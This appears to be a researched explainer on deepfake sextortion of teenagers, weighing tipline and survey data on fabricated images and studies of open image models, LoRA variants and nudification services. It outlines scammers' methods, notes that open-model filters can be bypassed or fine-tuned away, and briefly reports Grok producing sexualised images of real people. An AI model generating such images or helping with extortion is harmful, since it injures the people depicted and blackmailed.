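# Deepfake sextortion scams and the role of open image models

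## How financial sextortion works and what the FBI warned of

Sextortion is the threat to expose sexual images of someone unless that person meets a demand. When the demand is for money or gift cards, the crime is called financial sextortion. Its best-known victims are teenage boys, though adults are targets too, and the offender often lives in another country. Usually the offender first gets a real sexual image from the victim. Since at least 2021, some offenders have instead used a fabricated image, a sexual image that they claim shows the victim but that does not show the victim's body. It may be a photo edited by hand, a picture of somebody else, or a deepfake, which is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person made with AI. Anyone can download some of the AI models that produce such images for free, and people disagree about how much that matters for blackmail.

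### The usual crime

FRONTLINE's *A Canadian Teen Was Blackmailed After Sending Nude Images* (2026), a joint investigation by the US documentary series and the Associated Press (AP), covers a sextortion case from both sides. Such accounts are unusual because police never solve most cases. The reporters met the blackmailer, a student in his early 20s who gave his name as Ayomide, in Lagos. He was one of the online scammers whom Nigerians call Yahoo Boys. He showed them his chat histories, and they contacted the Canadian victim, who had by then turned 18.

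Ayomide, posing as a woman named Ava, followed a 15-year-old boy on TikTok. He followed foreign men and boys by the hundred. *Yahoo boy poses as woman to blackmail, extort Canadian teenager* (Ogunsemore, 2026), which retells the AP's findings for a Nigerian newspaper, includes his estimate that of every 50 people he followed, about ten followed him back and five of those would chat. Ayomide moved his conversation with the boy to an encrypted messaging app, sent a nude picture he had taken from the internet, and talked the boy into sending a real one of himself in return.

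Ayomide then threatened to send the photo to the boy's family, friends and employer. To show that he could, he sent back the boy's personal details and a screenshot of his TikTok followers. The boy paid $500 and asked whether they could now go their separate ways, but more than 100 WhatsApp messages followed over 11 days, until he stopped answering. The boy puts his losses at close to $2,000. Ayomide says the total was a few hundred dollars and that he never released the photo.

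*Sask. police alerting parents to be on the lookout for sextortion scams* (Maxwell, 2026) reports a warning from a Saskatchewan police unit that had received more than 20 sextortion reports from child victims in September 2026 alone. The police described the usual sequence, in which an offender poses as a girl of about the victim's age, builds trust, obtains intimate images and threatens to send them to family and friends. Cybertip.ca, Canada's national tipline for the online sexual exploitation of children, adds that offenders will negotiate. Demands have ranged from $9, all that one young person had in the bank, to $7,500, and a victim who pays can expect another demand.

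The work requires patience and a phone more than technical skill. Ayomide learned it from friends. FRONTLINE found that other beginners join so-called Hustle Kingdoms, where young men live and work together under an experienced scammer who takes a cut of their earnings.

### The step that a fabricated image replaces

Getting the picture is the slow and uncertain part. By Ayomide's own figures, nine out of ten people he approached never got as far as a conversation, and presumably not everyone who chatted sent a nude. An offender who fabricates the image can skip this step. He needs an ordinary photo that shows the victim's face, and many people have already put one online. He still has to reach the victim, credibly threaten to contact their family or friends, and collect the money.

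A fabricated image changes the threat. Someone who has sent a real photo fears that it will be exposed, whereas the target of a fabricated image knows it is false. The threat therefore works only if the target fears that other people will believe the image or share it anyway. The image needs only enough realism to convince a classmate who glances at it on a phone. More targets will probably ignore a fabricated image than a real one, which would reduce the advantage the offender gains by saving time.

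AI can also help elsewhere in the crime, for instance by making "Ava" more convincing. The FBI warned of this broader use in *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), saying that generative AI cuts the time and effort criminals need to deceive people. But a blackmailer who uses an AI-generated profile picture to obtain a real nude is still committing the traditional crime, rather than blackmailing the victim with a fabricated image.

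### How people make the fakes

The two techniques that matter most here are face swaps, which place one person's face on another person's body in an image or video, and nudification, which turns an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. Nudification software keeps the face and the setting and generates a body based on patterns in the many pictures it was trained on. In *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, a paper largely from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) point out that face swaps and similar edits start from an existing image of a real person. A model can also generate a picture from scratch, but the result may not resemble anyone in particular, which would make it of little use to a blackmailer.

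The software behind these techniques is usually a trained model, and anyone who has its weights, the numbers set during training, can run it. Some companies keep the weights on their own computers and give customers access through a website or an app, so they can see what customers ask for and refuse requests. Other developers publish the weights. Stable Diffusion is the familiar example of such an open image model, which anyone can download, run in private and modify. Mai and colleagues note that developers can no longer track open models once users download them. A developer can ask for contact details and make users accept rules, but cannot enforce the rules afterwards.

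People mostly modify image models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a chosen set of pictures so that they become good at one kind of output. A popular method, LoRA, leaves the original model unchanged and produces a small add-on file that adjusts a limited part of it. People can make these files with a few images and consumer hardware, and they share them separately from the model. Most uses of LoRA are unremarkable, but it can also specialise a general-purpose model in sexual images or in the likeness of a particular person.

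Mai and colleagues also separate a tool, which the user installs and runs, from a service, which somebody else runs and the user visits. A blackmailer who works from a phone, as Ayomide did, would more likely use a service than set up his own model. But the service may be built on an open model, in which case he depends on open weights without having downloaded any. People who share AI-made images rarely disclose how they made them, and it is difficult to trace an image back to a model. Some developers embed a hidden watermark in their models' output, so police who find a watermarked image on a seized device can identify the model that made it. Research is divided on whether fine-tuning a model removes the watermark.

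### The FBI notice of June 2023

The official warning that brought fabricated images to wide attention is the FBI's *Malicious Actors Manipulating Photos and Videos to Create Explicit Content* (2023), a public service announcement of 5 June 2023. Its central claim is short. As of April 2023, the bureau wrote, it had observed "an uptick in sextortion victims reporting the use of fake images or videos". (The wording leaves open whether the rise began in April or was merely visible by then. The bureau's French version, *Manipulation de photos et de vidéos par des opérateurs malveillants* (2023), has "since" April.)

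Offenders made the fake sexual images from pictures that victims had posted on social media or elsewhere on the web, photos that victims had sent them on request, or images they captured during video chats. Some victims had therefore been in contact with the offender before the fake was made.

Offenders typically made two kinds of demands. Some wanted money or gift cards and threatened to send the images to the victim's family members or social media friends. Others wanted the victim to send real sexual images or videos. Only the demand for payment is financial sextortion, and the FBI did not say how many reports involved each kind. A demand for real images can also lead to financial sextortion, because an offender who starts with a fake and obtains a real nude has a stronger threat and can then demand money.

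In its notice, the FBI gave no count of complaints, no earlier figure for comparison and no share of all sextortion. The "uptick" it described could be based on a handful of reports or several hundred. Much of the notice concerns people who circulate manipulated images to harass rather than extort someone, often without the victim's knowledge.

It named no product or model either. The only passage about tools is a footnote, which mentions mobile applications, "deepfake-as-a-service" and other publicly available tools, "often freely found online". The last phrase could refer to open models, but it also fits free websites, and "deepfake-as-a-service" plainly describes a hosted service. If the footnote points to any kind of tool, it points to apps and websites at least as much as to models that offenders run themselves.

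News coverage made the claim more specific. Satter (2023), in *FBI says artificial intelligence being used for 'sextortion' and harassment*, opened the Reuters report with a warning that criminals are "increasingly using artificial intelligence". That is a fair reading of the notice, which the FBI itself framed around deepfakes. But the underlying observation was that more victims were reporting fakes, and victims who know that the body in a picture is not theirs still have no way of knowing what software put it there.

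### Two Canadian alerts, five years apart

The practice predates 2023. In a 2021 alert, Cybertip.ca said it had started to receive reports of offenders who superimposed a young person's face on a photo or video so that the person appeared nude or engaged in a sex act. The offenders then demanded money or gift cards. In one report, a stranger video-called the victim, recorded the screen, edited the victim's face into a sexual video and threatened to post it. Some offenders also followed the victim's friends and relatives on social media to make the threat more credible, or opened accounts under a name similar to the victim's.

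Cybertip.ca did not mention AI in that alert. The telecoms company TELUS (2021) was already giving parents the same advice, in the same words, on 23 April 2021, about 16 months before the public release of Stable Diffusion. Extortion with fabricated images was therefore possible without open image generators. AI may still have been used, since free face-swap programs were already in circulation, but hand editing would also explain what the tipline described.

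By October 2026 Cybertip.ca was making a stronger claim, under the headline "AI deepfakes increasingly used in sextortion tactics". *AI is being used to make sexualized deepfakes of teens* (Desai, 2026) quotes the tipline as saying that offenders, who used to trick or coerce young people into sharing explicit images, are "increasingly bypassing this step" and creating fakes with AI tools, often from just a profile picture. Teenagers told the tipline that the source photos came from platforms including Instagram, Telegram, X and Discord, and many said they had paid.

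This goes further than the FBI did in 2023, because it describes fake images taking the place of real ones. Like the FBI, though, the tipline did not quantify "increasingly" or name a tool. In the Saskatchewan police warning, published the same day as Desai's report, the most common form of the crime still began with real images from teenage boys. Both statements can be true, because the use of fakes can grow quickly and still account for a minority of cases.

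Others in Canada had noticed the same thing earlier. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection said in *AI deepfakes* that it and the police were seeing AI-generated images used to sextort young people, with boys overwhelmingly extorted for money and girls more often for further sexual images. The centre also said that its tipline, Cybertip.ca, had processed close to 4,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of children in a year, but that figure covers deepfakes of every origin, including those made by schoolmates. In CTV News' *'Tip of the iceberg'*, Constable Heather Bangle, an Alberta investigator who had worked on cases in which pupils made pornographic images of a classmate, said the larger worry was the growing reports of scammers using AI-generated images to extort.

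### Individual cases

The best-known death linked to a fabricated image is that of Elijah Heacock, an American teenager. According to CBS News' *A teen died after being blackmailed with A.I.-generated nudes*, he received an AI-generated nude of himself with a demand for $3,000, and died by suicide shortly afterwards. His parents learned of the blackmail from his phone. CBS News named no tool, reported no arrest and did not explain how anyone had established that AI made the picture. Rebecca Portnoff, of the child-safety organisation Thorn, told the broadcaster that making such material no longer takes any technical skill and that a simple search turns up apps and websites for it. She was describing what is available to offenders in general, so her comments do not show which tool was used in this case.

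IANS's *Cyber extortionist arrested for blackmailing women using AI-morphed images* (2026) reports that Delhi police arrested a 30-year-old man on 4 June 2026 after a complaint from a 19-year-old woman. By the police account, a stranger sent her a manipulated image on WhatsApp and demanded Rs 30,000 (a few hundred US dollars) to delete it. Her family paid. Months later he got another Rs 10,000, kept asking for more, and pressed her for the contact details of other young women. She refused, the threats continued, and she went to the police. Free Press Journal's *Delhi Cyber Police Arrest Man For AI-Based Blackmail Of Young Women* (2026) adds that the man had posed as a recruiter. Apart from the missing first step, the case closely resembles the Canadian boy's, including the second demand after payment.

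These are allegations made after an arrest, and a conviction would be stronger evidence. The police's phrase, "AI-generated morphed images", does not identify the tool, which could have been a phone app, a face-swap website or an open model on the suspect's own computer.

Some complaints are harder to classify because they describe both real and fake material. In Free Press Journal's *Model Alleges AI Deepfake Blackmail, ₹15 Lakh Extortion Demand; Cyber Probe On*, a woman in Indore accused a man of using deepfakes to demand 1.5 million rupees from her. She also alleged that he had pressured her into undressing on a video call, secretly recorded it and sent the recording to some of her followers. If her account is true, it is not obvious whether the real or the fake material gave him more leverage over her.

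Cases and warnings like these are good evidence that the practice exists, that some victims pay, and that an ordinary photo can be enough to start with, but they don't establish how common it is. Agencies issue alerts when they notice something new, and blackmail cases involving AI are more likely to make the news than routine ones. A rise in reports may also partly reflect more victims knowing the word "deepfake". There is even less evidence about which software was used, because most descriptions of the images come from the people targeted, who never saw them made.

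The disputed question therefore has two parts. The first is how much financial sextortion relies on fabricated images, given that teenagers still send real ones to strangers in large numbers. The second is how much of the extortion that does use fabricated images would not have happened if offenders had been limited to hosted services built on closed models, older editing software and other people's photographs. This is the marginal contribution of open models, which anyone can download, and it could be small even if fabricated images turn out to be common.

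## How often the extortion images are fake

The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) has the longest-running count of financial sextortion. Its CyberTipline takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from technology companies and the public. NCMEC's *Where is Sextortion Happening?* (2024) lists 26,718 financial sextortion reports for 2023. According to NCMEC (2026), the number rose to more than 36,000 in 2024 and more than 50,000 in 2025, an average of 137 a day. *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion*, an AP story in the Daily Sitka Sentinel (November 2026), puts the 2026 total above 40,000 by August. At that pace, the total for the year would be at least 60,000.

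These totals include extortion with both real and fake images. Estimating how many of the images are fake requires other evidence, most of which is older or was collected for another purpose.

### Reports are not victims

A report is a message to the tipline about a suspected crime. One child's case can produce several reports, for instance if the child complains to every platform the offender used, and many cases are never reported. The tipline also covers only minors. In an earlier study of Reddit posts by victims of financial sextortion, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that only 38% of the victims were under 18.

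Most sextortion reports come from companies, so the count depends on what companies look for, what they can see and what the law requires them to report, all of which have changed recently. The REPORT Act, a 2024 US law, requires platforms to report online enticement, a category that includes sextortion. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* shows enticement reports up 158% in a year and acknowledges that the law affected the rise. Encryption lowers the count because platforms can't report messages they can't read. NCMEC told the AP that encryption contributed to a 19% fall in reports in 2024.

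The growth from 36,000 to 50,000 therefore shows that more cases are reaching the tipline. It is weaker evidence that the crime itself grew by more than a third, and it does not indicate whether offenders changed the kind of image they use.

### What the tipline reports contained up to 2023

Thorn and NCMEC's *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024) provides the most detailed evidence on the images. The researchers sampled two weeks of CyberTipline reports from every February, May, August and November between August 2020 and August 2023, more than 15 million reports in total. NCMEC's analysts had already labelled some of these as sextortion. A machine-learning system flagged further candidates, which people then checked by hand. The analysts' original labels covered only 44% of the 4,366 sextortion reports found in the 2022 samples.

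For each sextortion report, the researchers coded what the offender demanded and how he had obtained the image. They read incident descriptions and chat logs but did not examine attached screenshots or pictures, so they could code an image's source only if the text mentioned it.

Sextortion reports averaged an estimated 812 a week in the last year of the data. Of these, 348 contained an explicit demand for money. Another 208 or so were probably financial, because they had links to Nigeria or Côte d'Ivoire, where much financial sextortion originates. But the figures on images cover sextortion of every kind, so applying them to financial sextortion requires some caution.

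Only 30.6% of the reports contained any information on how the offender got the image. Of those, 82.3% showed signs of an exchange of images, usually with an offender posing as someone else, and 5.9% mentioned hacking. In 11.0%, the child said the offender had used a fabricated image. The categories overlap because a report could mention more than one method. For example, an offender might propose an exchange, be refused and then use a fake.

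Most of the fabricated images were pictures of somebody else that the offender passed off as the child, and did not involve AI. The rest included hand-edited photos and deepfakes, and Thorn and NCMEC did not publish separate figures for the two.

At least about 3.4% of all sextortion reports in the period involved a fabricated image, since 11.0% of the 30.6% of reports with information did (0.306 × 0.110 = 0.034). More than half of those images showed another person, so edited and AI-made images together account for less than 1.7% of all reports. At 812 reports a week, 3.4% is about 27 documented fabricated images, fewer than 14 of which required software.

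The true share is 3.4% only if none of the 69.4% of reports without information involved a fabricated image, which is hard to believe. Otherwise, it is 3.4% plus the product of 69.4% and the fraction of those reports that did. The table shows the result for four assumptions about that fraction. Its last column also assumes that pictures of other people make up the same proportion throughout.

| How common fabricated images are in reports without information | Fabricated images in all reports | Edited or AI-made images in all reports |
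|---|---|---|
| Absent | 3.4% | under 1.7% |
| Half as common as in the other reports | 7.2% | under 3.6% |
| Equally common | 11.0% | under 5.5% |
| Twice as common | 18.6% | under 9.3% |

The true share of fake images could be higher or lower than estimated, but two points suggest that the documented cases are too few. First, companies supplied 85% of the sextortion reports, often with only a few sentences of summary. A moderator who sees a threat may not know where the picture came from, so a report that doesn't give its origin is poor evidence that the picture was real. Second, an attempted exchange leaves a trace in the chat log, while an offender who makes a fake from a profile picture may never mention how he did it.

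On the other hand, children who never sent a picture have a strong reason to say so, while those who did may prefer to leave that out. Fabricated images would then be rarer in the reports that lack this information than in those that include it. Some children may also claim that a real image is fake. Thorn and NCMEC took victims' accounts at face value, but noted that a child coerced into sending an image might expect less judgement if they said it was hacked or deepfaked. Such false claims would inflate even the 3.4% figure.

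The most reasonable estimate for the share of fabricated images of all kinds seems to be between 3.4% and 11%, though the data don't rule out a higher share. For images that required editing or AI, the low estimate is below 1.7% and the high estimate is below 5.5%.

The bigger problem is that the data are old. The researchers fully coded no reports from after August 2023, two months after the FBI publicly warned about fabricated images. The last sample also lacks reports made directly by children and parents, because NCMEC had not finished processing them. The study's latest direct reports therefore date from May 2023, and direct reports are the most likely to include a victim's own explanation of the image. Thorn and NCMEC list deepfakes among the recent developments they had limited visibility into.

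Thorn's *Will I be Believed?* (2024), an article about deepfakes, later simplified this result to say that about 10% of financial sextortion reports "last year" involved inauthentic images. The original figure, 11.0%, covers only reports that explained how the offender got the image, and those reports include sextortion with other demands. Because the article is about deepfakes, readers may also assume that the 10% refers to deepfakes, but most of the inauthentic images were ordinary pictures of other people.

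In Axios' *AI's darkest turn*, Fallon McNulty of NCMEC's exploited children division says that scammers now contact children who have never spoken to them or sent them anything, using an explicit AI image made from a profile picture. Canada's tipline has reported the same pattern, so the share of fake images is probably higher today. McNulty did not say how many cases follow this pattern.

If the 2023 shares had still applied in 2025, about 1,700 of NCMEC's 50,000 financial sextortion reports would have included a documented fabricated image, or about 5,500 if such images were equally common in the reports without information. In either case, fewer than half of the fabricated images would have been edited or AI-made. These estimates are best treated as a baseline for measuring later growth.

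### What victims say when a survey asks them

Surveys avoid missing information by asking every victim about the image. For *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025), Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the United States between 27 September and 7 October 2024. It asked whether, while they were under 18, anyone had threatened to share a sexual image of them, "real or fake", to make them do something, and 285 people (24%) said yes.

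Thirteen per cent of these victims said that somebody had used AI to create a deepfake nude of them, and 23% said that the offender had used another person's photo and claimed it showed them. Victims could choose several answers, so the share who reported at least one of these two kinds of fake image lies between 23% and 36%.

Real images were still more common than fake ones. Forty-four per cent of victims said someone had recorded them or taken a screenshot without consent, most often of a disappearing message. In answer to a separate question, 44% said they had been threatened with an image they had knowingly shared, willingly or under pressure.

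Few of these cases were financial sextortion, the crime counted in NCMEC's financial totals. Only 22% of victims faced a demand for money. The most common demands were for more sexual images (39%) and a meeting in person (31%). More than a third of victims knew the offender offline, usually as a current or former partner or someone from school.

Thorn did not publish the share of deepfakes among victims who faced demands for money, and that share would be based on very few people. About 37 victims reported a deepfake, and 60 answered the follow-up question about payment. If deepfakes were equally common whatever the demand, about eight people would be in both groups. The overall figure of 13% is also imprecise, since sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 9% to 17%.

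The breakdown by gender is weak evidence against the idea that deepfakes are used mainly for financial extortion. Among male victims, 36% faced demands for money, compared with 13% of female victims, but 14% of each group reported a deepfake. If deepfakes were used mainly to extort money, male victims should have reported them more often. The sample of 105 male and 161 female victims is too small to rule out a modest difference.

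*Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents* (Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, but it is easy to misread. A polling company surveyed 1,953 people aged 16 to 18 in mid-2024. Of these, 220 (11.3%) had experienced sexual extortion, and 41.4% of the victims said the material had been "digitally manipulated".

Digital manipulation covers more than fabricated images. It includes an ordinary photo turned into a fake nude, but a victim could also use the phrase for a real nude that the offender had cropped, combined with a name or otherwise altered. Wolbers and colleagues did not define it as the use of AI. In their discussion, they describe the finding as manipulation of victims' "intimate images", which suggests that at least some of the originals were real. The 41.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how often offenders fabricate the image, and a worse one of how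 often they use AI.

Money played a larger part in the Australian cases. Half of the victims, 50.5%, faced a demand for money, a gift card or something else of financial value, while 43.6% faced a demand for more intimate material. About one in ten received both kinds of demand. As with Thorn's survey, the published results do not show how often manipulated material accompanied a demand for money, and the indirect evidence conflicts:

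- Among victims who knew the offender only online, 47.2% reported manipulated material, against 32.0% of those who had met the offender in person. The online offenders also demanded money more often.
- Men faced financial demands far more often than women, 79.3% against 33.6%, but were slightly less likely to report manipulated material, at 37.8% against 43.5%. That last difference was not statistically significant.

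The first comparison fits the idea that distant scammers rely more on altered images, but the second provides no evidence that manipulated images are more common when offenders demand money. Wolbers and colleagues also collected one set of answers per person, even from people who had been extorted more than once, so the manipulated image and the demand for money that a victim reported may belong to separate incidents.

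### Why the surveys give higher figures

The tipline and survey figures differ partly because they have different denominators. Every victim in a survey is asked about the image, so Thorn's survey should be compared with the informative tipline reports, 11.0% of which involved fabricated images, rather than with all reports, where the share was 3.4%. The survey's share was at least 23%. For AI-generated images specifically, the tipline figure is below 5.5% and the survey figure is 13%.

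The remaining gap has several plausible causes. People choosing from a list of answers mention things they would never write in a complaint. The populations also differ. Boys aged 14 to 17 made up 90% of the minors whose age and gender NCMEC knew, whereas Thorn found more female than male victims and many offenders from the victim's own school or family. Only 24% of the surveyed victims had reported the offender to a platform, and 14% to the police. If the people who report differ from those who do not, the tipline reports will not be representative of all cases.

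Timing probably contributes too, because the surveys took place about a year after the tipline data end, when AI tools were more widespread. But the surveys asked about experiences at any point in childhood, so a 20-year-old might have been describing something from before nudification apps existed. The 13% could therefore be too low for current cases.

Surveys of this subject also produce unstable results. In 2023, 6% of children aged 9 to 17 told Thorn, in response to a very similar question, that someone had threatened them in this way. The following year's survey found 20% among teenagers aged 13 to 17. Thorn suggests that the crime had grown, but also that respondents may have been less engaged in the earlier survey because the question came near the end. Since question placement may have contributed to this threefold difference, a difference of a few percentage points in the share of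 deepfakes deserves little weight.

### The 1.5 million AI-related reports

Discussions of AI and child exploitation often cite a far larger number, the count of AI-related CyberTipline reports. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 such reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. The makeup of these reports shows that the increase does not necessarily reflect a large amount of extortion.

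Amazon AI Services submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. They concerned possible child sexual abuse material that the company had detected in datasets for training AI, and they contained no information that police could use to find an offender or a victim. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the rest:

| What the 2025 report concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Abuse material in AI training data, from companies other than Amazon AI Services | over 12,000 |
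| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it by uploading a file with written instructions | over 30,000 |
| Users altering or otherwise processing abuse material with AI, without written instructions | over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |
| A link to AI, with too little information to tell how it was used | over 133,000 |

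The breakdown has no separate line for sextortion. Some extortion cases may well fall into one of these categories, especially the last, but the breakdown doesn't show how many. Most of the lines describe what someone did with a file or an AI tool, which is what the tool's operator can observe. Any later blackmail would usually happen on another company's platform.

The total of 1.5 million doesn't show how often extortion images are fake. Even if all 50,000 financial sextortion reports of 2025 had involved AI, they would make up about 3% of it. The growth rate doesn't show this either, because it mostly reflects one company's scanning of its training data.

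Companies can also leave the AI label off reports of AI-generated material. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos in CyberTipline reports as AI-generated. Companies had marked just over 11,000 as AI-generated, although the reporting form had included that option since October 2023. So a platform could report a sextortion case involving a deepfake without mentioning AI.

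NCMEC confirms that AI images occur in extortion. It has seen non-financial sextortion cases in which a child refuses to send a nude and the offender then creates one with AI to blackmail the child for more explicit images.

### A figure from 2026

More recent survey evidence covers the sharing of sexual images without consent, but not extortion. *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18, conducted in March and April 2026. In it, 6.4% of respondents said someone had shared sexual images of them without consent. Of those victims, 26.0% said AI was involved (95% confidence interval about 17% to 35%).

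The survey question covered only images that someone had shared. Most extortion consists of a threat, which the offender often never carries out, and most of the cases in the survey may not have involved a demand. "AI" in the survey also included altered voices and chatbots. But Cubitt and colleagues counted "I don't know" answers as cases without AI, so their figure probably understates AI use in the experiences they measured.

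Among victims of image sharing, 37.5% of boys said that AI was involved, compared with 19.7% of girls, even though girls were more often victims overall. Boys are also the main targets of financial sextortion, so scams that use fabricated images could explain the difference, but so could classmates making fake nudes of one another. The survey had no questions about who was responsible or what they wanted.

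## What studies of open image models and nudification tools show

Extortion reports rarely identify the software used to make an image, so evidence about tools has to come from other sources. One research team counted publicly shared models, another traced images posted on a forum, and a third mapped the technologies involved. None of them observed blackmailers directly, so how far their findings apply to extortion depends on whether blackmailers need the same things as the people they studied.

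### What open weights allow

A company that runs a model on its own computers can check each request, inspect the finished picture and close a customer's account. Someone who downloads an open image model can leave out such checks, because the software runs on their own machine. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, therefore regard filters on open models as often ineffective. No operator keeps a record of what the user made, either, so police who want a record have to find the user's device first.

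Some developers instead remove sexual pictures from the training data so that the model never learns to produce them, but fine-tuning can restore this ability. The makers of Wan, an open video model, report filtering their training data, but Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) note in *From Celebrities to Anyone* that users can still fine-tune the model to produce sexual content.

Most users don't have to specialise a model themselves, because other people share specialised variants as files. When a site deletes one of these files, copies elsewhere remain. In 2025, a large model-sharing site banned models of real people, and users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another site (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*). Cui and colleagues examined an archive of sexual variants that was still online and found that 63% of the variants had at some point disappeared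 from the site that first published them.

### Models of particular people

Hawkins and colleagues measured the supply of model variants that depict real people by collecting the public records of every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on one large model-sharing site. Nearly all of these models were for making realistic pictures of a named person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of them, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Four out of five were LoRA add-on files.

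The team also labelled 15,349 variants from two sites by hand, leaving out those that hardly anyone had downloaded. All were variants of Stable Diffusion or Flux, another open image model. Just over 2,000 were for making pictures of identifiable people, and 96% of these depicted women.

The number of models that serve a sexual purpose is harder to establish, because the team generated no images, for ethical reasons, and relied on names, tags and descriptions. Only 0.2% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "nude", though 14.5% were tagged "sexy". In the hand-labelled set, about 12% of the models of real people also counted as sexual, usually because the subject worked in the adult industry. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that uploaders disguise their models' purpose to stay within the sites' rules. That is plausible, but the share of models that people use to make fake nudes remains unknown.

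The download total has a similar weakness. It doesn't show how many people downloaded the models or how many images they made, because one person can download fifty models out of curiosity or make thousands of images with a single one.

Most of these models are useless for financial sextortion because they produce pictures of the person they were trained on, such as an actress, and a blackmailer needs pictures of the teenager he is writing to. He could train a variant on the teenager, but even the least demanding models that Hawkins and colleagues describe needed about 20 photos of one person, which is a lot of preparation for a target who probably won't reply.

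A scammer who targets one prominent or wealthy person may find a ready-made model of that victim, since such models exist even for people who are not very famous. About 3% of the "Celebrity" models had an Instagram tag, and at least one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers.

The models are also a poor match for the usual victims, teenage boys, because nearly all of the models depict women. Ding and colleagues mention a 2019 undressing app that could not process pictures of men because it was trained only on pictures of women. Neither team tested whether newer tools have the same limitation.

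The evidence about how much skill fine-tuning takes is more relevant to extortion. 2,804 accounts had uploaded at least one "Celebrity" model, and almost half of them had uploaded exactly one, so hobbyists can do fine-tuning. The same skill can produce a general variant that works on anybody's photo. Among the model links on the forum 4chan, Cui and colleagues found 1,451 that their publishers described as sexual. Of these, 864 reproduced a particular person, nearly always a female celebrity. The other 587 specialised in a kind of scene or a group of people, and some of those might be useful against a stranger.

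### What people post on 4chan

Cui and colleagues also studied the images themselves, collecting 80,366 posts made between 27 January and 8 March 2026 on a 4chan board where anonymous users ask for sexual images. Automated classifiers picked out the sexual images, separated AI-made pictures from real photographs and judged whether the person shown was a celebrity. The team checked a random sample of 200 videos, found that over 98% were AI-made sexual content, and so counted every video. This gave 24,105 items, and a commercial detector then estimated which model had produced each one.

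| Kind of item | Number | Most common models |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated in full | 13,539 | Stable Diffusion family 42.4%, Flux 15.3% |
| Real photos altered to make the person appear nude | 2,363 | No attribution |
| Videos | 8,203 | Wan 66.5%, Hunyuan 7.3% |

Every model named in the table is open, and Cui and colleagues conclude that open models dominate production. That is clearly true for videos and also true for images, though by a smaller margin. The Stable Diffusion family is the largest source of images but accounts for less than half of them, and adding Flux brings the total to 57.7%.

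The altered photos matter most for extortion, because a blackmailer who has one profile picture would most likely alter it in this way. But Cui and colleagues did not attribute these images to specific models, because detectors often mistake them for real photographs. Stable Diffusion's share of all still images would be 36% if none of the altered photos came from it and 51% if all of them did. The study therefore can't show which models people use to make these altered photos.

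Celebrity pictures also push the figure up. SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, accounted for 36.4% of celebrity images but only 18.2% of images of other people. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to the many ready-made model variants for depicting celebrities. Among videos, by contrast, Wan accounted for 61.0% of those showing celebrities and 70.7% of the rest. A video model like Wan can animate a single photo without anyone training a variant first. The video figures are the study's best evidence that people use open models to make fakes of private individuals. Their relevance to extortion is uncertain, because the FBI's 2023 notice mentions fake videos but not how often blackmailers use them.

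Non-celebrities appeared in 55.8% of the items, compared with 4.7% in earlier research, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a shift towards ordinary targets. Some of the difference is probably because earlier work included a marketplace that allowed only celebrities, whereas the 4chan board allows anyone. The celebrity classifier was also right on only 88% of a 100-image test set.

Most people on the board who wanted a picture asked someone else to make it. Cui and colleagues counted 16,876 requests, three quarters of them for pictures of non-celebrities, and matched 22.6% to a reply that showed the same person. The true rate is likely higher, since face matching misses some replies. A group of 61 regular posters supplied a fifth of all items, including one who posted 780, and some of the group advertised paid private commissions. So one person with an open model can make pictures for many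 people who have never downloaded one, and a blackmailer could in principle be among the customers.

Cui and colleagues observed what happened on the board, not what requesters did with the pictures elsewhere, so their study does not show that any were used for blackmail. Evidence on motives points mostly to reasons other than money. For *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, analysed requests for such images and related online discussions. It found sexual gratification and voyeurism, but more fundamentally a wish for control and power. Many people posted the results publicly to humiliate the target. A blackmailer who wants money has reason to keep the picture private, because he loses much of his leverage once everyone has seen it.

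### The models behind hosted services

A detector that recognises Stable Diffusion in a picture can't show whether the model ran on the poster's own computer or on the server of a website that charges by the image. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2024) audited 20 such websites in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*. According to Cui and colleagues' summary of the audit, customers only had to upload a photo and click, and some services charged as little as six cents an image.

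Many people use these services. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* puts the combined traffic of 31 websites at almost 21 million visits a month in May 2025. One leading service had 1.98 million visits to its main address in October 2025, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. By comparison, the "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues counted averaged fewer than 600,000 downloads a month. Visits aren't equivalent to downloads, though, since many visitors presumably leave without making anything.

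Ding and colleagues mapped the technologies behind AI-made intimate images, using more than 100 sources, including academic papers, journalism, laws and tool documentation. They sorted the technologies into 11 categories. Three are used to create the images: training data, the models trained on it, and interfaces to those models, such as nudification apps. The other eight help people distribute images, find tools, run them or take payment.

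The map covers technologies for which several sources document a role, but it does not estimate how many images pass through each one. Ding and colleagues include threats made for financial gain in their definition of the abuse, though their two worked examples concern the chatbot Grok and US law rather than extortion. Grok shows that a hosted tool need not depend on open weights. In late December 2025, it produced thousands of sexualised images of real people with a model that its developer, xAI, kept on its own computers.

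Ding and colleagues know of no study that has examined the link between nudification apps and their underlying models. The apps advertise "generative AI" without disclosing which model they run.

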